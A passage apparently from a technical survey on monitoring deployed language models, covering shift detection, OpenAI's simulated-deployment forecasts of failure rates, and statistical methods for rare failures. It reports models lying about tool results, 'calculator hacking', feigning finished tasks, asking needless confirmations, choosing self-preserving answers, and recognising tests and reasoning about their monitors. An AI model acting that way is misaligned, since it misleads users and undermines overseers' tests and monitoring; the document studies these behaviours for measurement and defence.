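| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
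| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The size of the measured shift doesn't predict the losses across the three kinds of setting. User groups had the smallest shift, but their models lost almost as often as those from other locations, where the shift was far larger. Perplexity was slightly lower for user groups than for random samples, so it gave no warning. Within the time settings, shift and losses both rose as the gap between training and testing grew. A company that has calibrated a shift score on one kind of change therefore can't assume that the same score means the same harm for another.

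Part of the contrast comes from the design. In the time settings, both models trained on prompts from the earliest months onwards, so their training data overlapped, whereas in the other settings they trained on separate groups. Heavy users also tended to repeat templates, so an oracle may have trained on near-copies of its test prompts even though no prompt appeared in both the training and test sets.

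The average loss of 73% that Seegmiller and Preum report is the share of comparisons lost, not a drop in quality. A model whose answers are only slightly worse each time can lose 88% of comparisons. The main results don't include a comparison between two models trained on random samples of the same prompts, which would show how often a model loses without any shift.

### Using alarms to decide when to label

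If some correct answers arrive later, the company can test for harm directly. Prinster and colleagues run two martingales, one that uses only the inputs and one that uses the model's errors. Once the first detects a shift, the method reweights the reference sample to match the new inputs, and the second tests whether the errors are still typical. In their example, a model predicts the risk of sepsis. A moderate shift towards younger patients raises no alarm, because the reference sample contains enough of them. A much older population raises an alarm, as does a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children, even if the patients' ages stay the same.

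*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies betting to the error rate, so the wealth grows if the error rate exceeds a tolerated level. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a version that works without labels by replacing the unknown error rate with a lower bound. It then takes a lower bound on that bound, so the alarm can come late.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors signals that don't require labels, such as the MMD. When these signals suggest drift, the system requests more labels for a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds a set limit, the system stops predicting or hands cases to people, and it may go back to an earlier model or retrain.

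Such a bound gets tighter with more labels. If the company grades 100 random outputs from the past week and finds five errors, a standard bound (Hoeffding's) puts the week's error rate below about 17% with 95% confidence. With 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, the bound is about 9%. Lamaakal and colleagues need a somewhat wider bound, because theirs must hold at every time step at once.

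## Counting rare failures: OpenAI's simulated deployments

Grading 1,000 outputs is enough to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, but some failures occur only a few times in 100,000 responses. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published a way to forecast such rates before a model's release. They have the new model answer old conversations and count the failures. Their study shows what a large labeled sample can achieve, whereas density estimates don't use labels.

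### Replaying old conversations

The researchers pick a random user message from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep only the conversation up to that point. The new model writes the next response, and GPT-5 Thinking grades it for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. With K failures in N responses, the forecast failure rate is (K + ½)/(N + 1), which is never zero. After the release, the same grader counts failures in the new model's real responses.

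The study covers about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of these are GPT-5.4's own, which the researchers used to check their forecasts for that model. They made those forecasts from roughly 200,000 conversations that users had with its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

Because the same grader produces both counts, missing half of all failures would halve both the forecast and the observed rate, and the comparison between them would still be fair. But this also means that an accurate forecast doesn't show that the grader finds most failures. To detect dishonesty, the grader depends on the model's written reasoning to reveal what the model intended.

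### Forecasts compared with last release's rates

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts. Assuming that every rate stayed the same as for GPT-5.2 gives 0.87, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 either way. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 responses:

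| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers preregistered the prediction that their forecasts would be more accurate than using the previous release's rates. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed counts. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the data don't support the prediction. Its gain in the category for lying about tools almost offset its loss in the one for invented facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

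The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's tests on "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models failed. These tests cover only nine kinds of disallowed content. Among the 13 cases where the rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because no model produced any extremist content on them. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

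Rates changed by at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, and in 8 of those 11 the simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the last release's rate was. Looking only at these categories favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least 1.5 in them. In the other nine categories, the last release's rate was closer in six. A company doesn't know before the release which group a category will belong to.

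The forecasts for GPT-5.4 also weren't all made before its release. The researchers improved the simulation in April 2026, a month after the release, and registered new forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures. They therefore don't count the simulation's final advantage over the challenging prompts (p = 0.047) as a confirmed result.

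### Why the simulation missed calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, or about three failures in 200,000 responses, which was too low by a factor of 21. If the simulated model had behaved like the real one, the graders would have found about 70 failures, so chance can't explain the difference.

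To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. Both the model and the conversations then matched the real deployment, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation or from chance. They compared these results with those from GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of a change in what users send. The simulation contributed much more to the largest errors than the change in conversations did. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

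The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference, since removed, between their software for generating responses and ChatGPT's. Tools are harder to reproduce because a web search or a file may give a different result later. For coding agents, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools, then showed another model a real and a simulated transcript and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it mistakenly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about the level of guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

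Such errors would carry over to a detector that used simulated outputs as its reference sample. If the detector could pick up calculator hacking, it would flag the behaviour from the first day, because the real model did it about 20 times as often as the simulated one. That alarm would be useful, but the detector would also flag any harmless difference between the two sets of software, and the company would have to read the outputs to tell the two kinds of alarm apart.

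### Which outputs should be the reference

Transcripts of a model's safety tests may look nothing like ordinary use, although they are the obvious reference sample because evaluators have already checked the outputs. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and attempts to provoke deception. In each of six groups of tests, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

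Both the prompts and the responses differed between the tests and real use. The model reasoned about how it was being graded or monitored in 62% and 76% of transcripts from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of transcripts from real use.

If a density fitted to the test transcripts separated the two kinds of transcript as well as GPT-5.2 did, a threshold that flagged about 1% of test transcripts would flag about 95% of ordinary conversations. These alarms would be correct, because the model would be operating outside the conditions covered by the tests. But they would start on the first day, and the detector could hardly reveal a later change because it would already be flagging almost everything. A density might separate the transcripts less well than a language model that can recognize tests. The six groups also didn't include the challenging prompts, which come from real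 conversations and may look more ordinary.

Old conversations with the previous model match real use much better, but the new model should answer some of them differently, so a detector would flag its improvements. Outputs from the new model's first weeks come from the right users and the right model, but if nobody has checked them, any failure present from the start becomes part of the detector's baseline.

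Simulated outputs avoid both problems, because they come from the new model and graders can check them before release. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of them as evaluations, close to the 5.38% for real conversations. With 224,000 simulated and 300,000 real conversations, even this small gap is about four standard errors, so a two-sample test on that many outputs would probably report a shift.

The match may not last as models change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Part of the difference may therefore come from the models rather than the simulation.

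The reference sample also has to cover the right period and users. In the GPT-5 study, failure rates often varied more between weeks of a single release than between one release and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A reference sample from one week could therefore make the next week look shifted. The researchers think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts, so a company has to use recent data while including enough weeks to show the normal variation. The researchers also left out business customers, API users and conversations with attached files, so a detector built on their sample could flag an ordinary spreadsheet upload as a shift.

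Outside researchers don't have recent conversations. Williams and colleagues also ran their simulations on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulations correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time. Old public conversations are therefore a usable starting point for comparing models, but they poorly represent what a current model normally produces.

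### What zero failures can show

Suppose the graders find no failures of a certain kind in n random responses. If the true rate is p, the probability of this is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

The probability of seeing no failures in n samples drops to 5% when pn is about 3, where p is the failure rate. If the company sees no failures, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

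| Responses without a failure | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

The first row is a real case from the simulation with 54,218 tasks, in which a monitor rated misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. It rated 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's 3 or more, and it never gave a 4, which means an action that is part of a broader misaligned plan. The bound of 1 in 18,000 holds only if the monitor detects every such action. If it detects half of them, the bound doubles to 1 in 9,000. OpenAI reports that only false positives and synthetic tests have produced a 4, so nobody knows how many real cases the monitor would detect.

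The GPT-5 study uses a stricter calculation for new kinds of failure. The researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's responses, or about 1 in 35,000. With 700,000 real responses, the rule of three would give a threshold of 1 in 233,000, almost seven times lower.

The difference comes from two assumptions. The researchers assumed their automated search would notice a new kind of failure only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. For a 95% chance of ten or more occurrences, the expected number must be 15.7 instead of 3. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once and divided the 5% risk among them, which raises the expected number to 20. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives 0.00286%.

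The calculation also assumes that the search never misses a failure that occurs ten times or more. The only evidence for this is that the researchers found calculator hacking in a retrospective search of simulated responses from GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. They call this evidence limited because calculator hacking was relatively common.

The 0.003% applies to real responses after the release. With 200,000 simulated responses before the release, the same calculation gives 1 in 10,000. A new kind of failure just below that rate could go undetected in the simulation and then occur almost 1,000 times in the first 10 million real responses.

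OpenAI says that the method can't measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 contains one failure on average and has a 63% chance of containing at least one. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it in a million is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 200,000. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 30 million conversations, and the stricter calculation with ten occurrences requires 200 million. At 100 million conversations a day, users would encounter this failure about ten times a day. The alternatives to a larger sample are to search for conversations that provoke the failure or to extrapolate from milder outputs.

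### Ten failures among 10,000 false flags

The graders count only the failures they have instructions for. A density detector can flag a failure that nobody has thought of, but it also flags unusual outputs that are harmless. Suppose a detector catches every failure but also flags 1% of harmless outputs. If one output in 100,000 is a failure, then among a million outputs it flags the ten failures and about 10,000 harmless outputs. Someone who spends a minute on each would need about 167 hours to read them all.

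The company could instead watch the total number of flags. Without any failures, this number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 100, so ten extra flags are only 0.1 standard deviations. The excess grows in proportion to the number of outputs and the noise only as its square root. If α is the false alarm rate and e the share of failures, an excess of three standard deviations requires

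$$n = \frac{9\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{e^2} = \frac{9 \times 0.0099}{(10^{-5})^2} \approx 900 \text{ million}$$

outputs. This is the same square law as in the batch tests on text. By then the company would have had about 9,000 failures.

Even 900 million outputs are enough only if the company knows the false alarm rate almost exactly, because the failures raise the share of flagged outputs only from 1% to 1.001%. Setting the threshold with 10,000 held-out outputs leaves the false alarm rate uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points, 200 times that increase. Harmless changes in traffic can also be much larger than 0.001 points. In the comparison of real and simulated conversations, the share labelled as evaluations differed by 0.26 points.

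A stricter threshold, with a false alarm rate of 0.01%, reduces the required number of outputs to 9 million if the failures are so unusual that the detector still catches all of them. If it catches only one in ten, the number rises 100-fold, back to 900 million. The best threshold therefore depends on how unusual the failures are, which the company doesn't know in advance.

### Higher criticism

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study a test that tries all thresholds at once. The statistician John Tukey had introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced 12.5. Tukey proposed to compare the number of significant tests with the number expected by chance. Donoho and Jin make this comparison at every significance level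 and keep the largest excess:

$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_i \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(i/n - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of the n p-values, and i/n is the share of p-values at or below p₍ᵢ₎. The statistic measures the excess in standard deviations.

Take a million scores from a standard normal distribution and shift 100 of them upwards by 3. The table gives the expected numbers above several thresholds:

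| Threshold | Unshifted scores above it | Shifted scores above it | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 9,900 | 75 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 50 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 2.8 |
| 4.75 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |

A detector with a 1% false alarm rate uses the first row and finds almost no evidence of a shift. The strongest evidence comes from scores well above 3, the average of the shifted scores, because unshifted scores become rare faster than shifted ones as scores increase. Higher criticism finds this region even when the size of the shift and the number of scores it affects are unknown.

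A single very small p-value can make the statistic large by chance, so Donoho and Jin recommend ignoring p-values below 1/n. With that change, their approximation gives a threshold of about 3.5 for a 5% false alarm rate on a million scores. The test would detect the shift in the table more than half the time.

They also prove how large a shift has to be for any test to find it. Write the share of shifted scores as n^(−β) and the size of the shift as √(2r ln n). As n grows, detection becomes certain if r is above

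$$\rho(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12 & \text{if } \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34 \\ \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \text{if } \tfrac34 < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

and impossible if r is below it. Above this boundary, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test does, even though the best test has to know both the share and the size of the shift. For 100 shifted scores in a million, β is 2/3 and the boundary is a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations. For ten, β is 5/6 and the boundary is about 3.1.

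These figures hold in the limit as the number of scores grows without bound, and a million scores is far from that limit. If 100 of the million are shifted by 2.1, the expected excess is at most about 0.6 standard deviations at any threshold, so the test would usually miss them. Reaching the table's excess of 4.0 takes a shift of 3 for 100 scores, or about 4.5 for ten. Donoho and Jin warn that the required sample can become enormous close to the boundary. In their simulation, they shifted 1,000 of a million scores by 2.04. The expected counts above a threshold of 3.5 are then 72 shifted scores and 233 unshifted ones, an excess of 4.7 standard deviations.

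For the rarest failures, higher criticism has little or no advantage over checking whether the highest score is too high. With ten shifted scores in a million, both methods have the same boundary. With 100, the boundary is 2.1 for higher criticism and 2.2 for the highest score. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has the same boundary as the highest score. Higher criticism is much better only when more scores have shifted, such as 1,000 in a million.

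All these results assume that the company knows the distribution of unshifted scores, including its far tail. If it instead computes p-values from 10,000 held-out scores, none can be below 1/10,001, so the test loses all the evidence above a threshold of about 3.7. The number of unshifted scores above the largest held-out score averages about 100 and varies by about as much from one held-out set to another, which is far more than the 24 or so that the shifted scores add.

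A KDE gives smaller p-values, but they can be badly wrong. In the earlier example, the KDE gave about 11 of a million unshifted scores a p-value below one in a million, when only one would be expected. Higher criticism would show this as an excess of ten standard deviations, even though nothing had shifted.

Counting the reference scores above a threshold avoids this error but requires a very large reference sample. In a sample of 100 million, about 100 scores would lie above 4.75, enough to estimate the false alarm rate at that threshold to within about 10%. A sample of that size would contain more than 70 times as many conversations as Williams and colleagues analysed.

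## Estimating probabilities beyond the sample

When a sample contains no failures, the rule of three gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate could be just under that bound or a million times lower, and nothing in the sample shows which. To estimate a probability so far beyond the data, the company has to rely on an assumption in place of the missing observations.

### One family of tails

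Extreme value theory provides such an assumption for scores. Its early results, from the 1920s onwards, concerned the largest value in a block of observations. In the 1970s researchers began studying all the values above a high threshold, as *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) describes.

Let u be the threshold and y a distance beyond it. Among the scores S above u, the share that exceed it by more than y is approximately

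$$P(S > u + y \mid S > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

This is the tail of the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale σ sets the typical distance beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is positive, the tail falls only as a power of y. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and when ξ is negative, the tail ends at y = σ/|ξ|. The approximation improves as u rises, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that most well-known distributions satisfy the condition for it.

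Suppose 1% of scores lie above u, the scale is 1, and the company wants the probability of a score more than 10 units beyond u. It multiplies the formula by 0.01:

| Shape | Probability of a score beyond u + 10 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 (the tail ends at u + 5) |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.2 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Increasing the shape from 0 to 0.2 raises the probability 90-fold, but a sample of 10,000 scores is hardly enough to distinguish the two shapes. Only 100 of those scores are above the threshold, and the standard error of a shape fitted to k scores by maximum likelihood is about (1 + ξ)/√k. If the true shape is 0, the standard error is therefore about 0.1, and the fitted shape will usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2, the full range of the table. The fitted scale tends to err in the opposite direction, which offsets part of the error. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would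 require a sample of a million scores.

*Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025), which analyses climate simulations, fixes the shape parameter at 0 to stabilise the extrapolation. This removes the noise from estimating the shape but adds a bias if the true shape isn't 0, and more data won't reduce that bias.

Choosing u involves a trade-off similar to choosing the bandwidth, because a lower threshold leaves more scores to fit but makes the approximation worse. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) describes a property called threshold stability, which allows a partial check. If the formula holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold, and the shape stays the same. With a shape of 0.2, for example, raising u by 5 would increase the scale from 1 to 2 but leave the shape unchanged. If the fitted shape keeps drifting as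 the company raises u, the threshold is still too low. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) includes this check in a preregistered protocol for language-model scores, along with tests of goodness of fit and effect size.

The assumption gives much better estimates than a KDE on the earlier example of 10,000 standard normal scores. The true probability of a score above 5 is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, while the KDE with the usual bandwidth gave 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. An exponential tail above 2.33, the level that 1% of scores exceed, gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ if its scale is the exact average exceedance. That is 13 times too high, because a normal tail thins out faster than an exponential one. Matching the variance of the exceedances as well gives a shape of −0.09 and a probability of 6.5 × 10⁻⁸, about four times too low. Estimating the scale and shape from the 100 scores above 2.33 would add a lot of noise,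 but the result wouldn't depend almost entirely on the largest score, as the KDE's does.

### Elicitation probabilities

If a grader only marks each response as a failure or not, the company has no continuous scores whose tail it could fit. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a continuous quantity instead, each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's response to that query shows the behaviour in question. If a model refuses a dangerous request 997 times in 1,000 attempts and complies 3 times, the estimated elicitation probability is 0.003. A test with one response per query would probably have recorded only a refusal.

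The researchers transform each probability p into a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. They fit a straight line that relates ψ to the logarithm of the share of queries with a higher score, then extend the line to rarer queries. A straight line means an exponential tail, so the method amounts to a generalised Pareto tail for ψ with the shape fixed at 0.

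Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log p falls by the same factor, where p is the highest elicitation probability among them. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the next tenfold increase takes it to 2.67 and the one after that to 1.78. The forecast for the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries is therefore 10^(−1.78), or about 1 in 60, although no query in a typical evaluation set of 1,000 came close to that.

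Jones and colleagues justify the straight line partly by analogy with training. A language model's loss falls as a power of the computation used to train it, and drawing more queries to find the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes a shape of 0 plausible but does not prove it.

The elicitation probabilities also give the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of n queries once:

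$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 20,000, the aggregate risk is over 99%, even though each query poses little risk on its own.

### Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries

The main experiment covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 of the others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. Real harmful answers can be worded in many ways, but to save computation the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

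Seventy-two percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The 86% figure in the paper's introduction is for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can tilt it considerably.

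For comparison, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to all the scores ψ in the evaluation set. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the highest probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten. A curve fitted to all the scores mostly reflects the middle of the distribution, as does a bandwidth chosen for overall accuracy.

In a smaller test, the team sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Errors were also small when the team varied the system prompt and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. But those questions were synthetic, and a model may behave differently when it isn't choosing between two given answers.

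### When the queries change

All these forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study shifts between the two. They hope that past queries often represent future ones, but mention that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new applications for it.

In the example with a forecast of 1 in 60, suppose someone publishes a new phrasing for a dangerous request, and it works half the time. If one query in 10,000 then uses it, 100,000 queries will contain about ten of these, and the highest elicitation probability will be 0.5. The line was fitted before the phrasing was published, so it contains no information about it.

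The same error can occur without any shift. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a rare group of cases that makes up a share ε of both samples. The probability that all m evaluation cases miss the group while at least one of N deployment cases belongs to it is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\,\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\right] \approx e^{-m\epsilon}\,(1-e^{-N\epsilon})$$

With ε = 1/10,000, m = 1,000 and N = 100,000, this is about 90%. The evaluation would need far more than 100,000 queries for the ten highest scores to come mostly from the rare group. With around 10,000 queries, the sample might contain none from the rare group or three, and the forecast would depend heavily on how many it contained.

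### Importance sampling

Instead of extrapolating, one can sample where failures are common and correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the distribution of inputs and q(x) another distribution that produces failures more often. The probability of a failure under p is

$$P_p(\text{failure}) = E_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ causes a failure}\}\right]$$

Each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x), which is small if q makes that input much more likely than p does.

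If scores again follow a standard normal distribution and any score above 5 is a failure, 65,536 ordinary draws will contain an average of 0.02 failures. If the draws instead come from a normal distribution centred at 5, half of them will be failures on average. A draw of 5.2 gets a weight of e^(−13.5), or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 such draws, the estimate is typically within 8% of the true failure probability, 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling would need about 600 million draws to be as precise.

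The sampling distribution has to cover every region where failures occur. If scores below −5 were failures too, draws centred at 5 would practically never reach them, so the estimate would be half the true probability. The 1,000 draws would give no sign of the error. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that searching for harmful prompts without any weights can find extreme failures but leaves their probability under ordinary prompts unknown.

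Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolation on three small language models of one, two and four layers. They used each method to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare token, given random strings from one of eight distributions, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. They chose tokens whose probabilities, measured on 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times.

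One importance sampler, ITGIS, used the model's gradients to make helpful tokens more common at each position separately. The other, MHIS, took a random walk through complete inputs, so it could find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

Both extrapolation methods used ordinary inputs. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation vector into its component along one important direction and the remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many of these would produce the target token. Recombining the parts this way is valid only if they are independent. If large components occur only with certain remainders, the model would never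 produce many of the artificial vectors.

With π as the true probability and π̂ as the estimate, the loss was

$$\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi} - \ln\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi} - 1$$

A tenfold underestimate costs 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate 1.4. The table shows the average over the eight input distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
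| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better than extrapolation on all three models, and GLD hardly improved on a constant guess. More samples improved QLD only up to a point, so its independence assumption limited its accuracy. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation where a search can't succeed. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

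Later work applies sampling to whole texts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) changes a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweights the answers to match the original model's distribution. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) also sample complete responses from a distribution that favours rare ones.

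### Multilevel splitting

A small probability can also be written as a product of larger ones. One standard normal score in ten exceeds 1.28, one in ten of those exceeds 2.33, and one in ten of the scores above each level exceeds the next, through 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. The probability of exceeding 4.75 is therefore 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

To estimate the probability of a score above 4.75, the method starts with 2,000 ordinary scores, of which about 200 exceed 1.28. It discards the rest and copies the 200 until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy in small random steps that follow the normal distribution, rejecting any step that goes below 1.28. After enough steps, the copies are close to a fresh sample of scores above 1.28, and about 200 of them exceed 2.33, the next level. In the ideal case, each level adds a relative error of about 7%, so all six together give about 16%.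 The six levels use 12,000 scores, whereas 12,000 ordinary draws would have a 1.2% chance of containing any score above 4.75.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) applied this method to the activations of the three models that Wu and Hilton had used. Their version, GA-AMLS, measures how far the target token's score is above or below the highest competing score. At each level it keeps the best 40% of 2,000 activation vectors, so it needs about 13 levels to reach a probability of 10⁻⁵ and 23 to reach 10⁻⁹.

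They also changed the scoring. The 2024 loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Someone who needs such an estimate in practice doesn't have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's loss needs no adjustment:

$$B(\pi, \hat\pi) = \int_{\pi}^{\hat\pi} \frac{t - \pi}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt$$

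The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With α = 1.5, underestimating and overestimating by the same factor give about the same loss. A higher α penalises underestimates more, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the 2024 loss. Parulekar and Liu weight the losses so that the same relative error gives about the same weighted loss at a probability of 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
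|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

The importance samplers, which had done best in 2024, did worst because they often found no failures and returned zero. With the symmetric loss, GA-AMLS did best on two models and roughly tied with QLD on the third. With α = 2, QLD did best on all three because it tends to overestimate. A company that worries more about missed failures than false alarms might therefore prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate. QLD is also 300 to 400 times faster than GA-AMLS.

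The true probabilities are uncertain too. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in the 4.3 billion inputs, which gives its estimated probability a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently with the symmetric loss. GA-AMLS kept its advantage when they gave more weight to the rarest remaining tokens.

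### The assumed tail of the activations

The random steps must follow a density, but nobody knows the true density of the activations. GA-AMLS first rescales 65,536 recorded vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then assumes that every coordinate independently follows a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The estimate depends on this assumption beyond the range of the recorded vectors.

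For a single coordinate, the choice is the same as the choice of shape in the generalised Pareto formula. A t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has a shape of 1/ν, so five degrees give 0.2, while a normal distribution has a shape of 0. Parulekar and Liu tested several values on the two-layer model with 12 tokens from each of three input distributions. For hexadecimal strings, the table shows how often the estimate was too low by a factor of at least 1,000:

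| Assumed distribution | Shape | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.33 | 0% |
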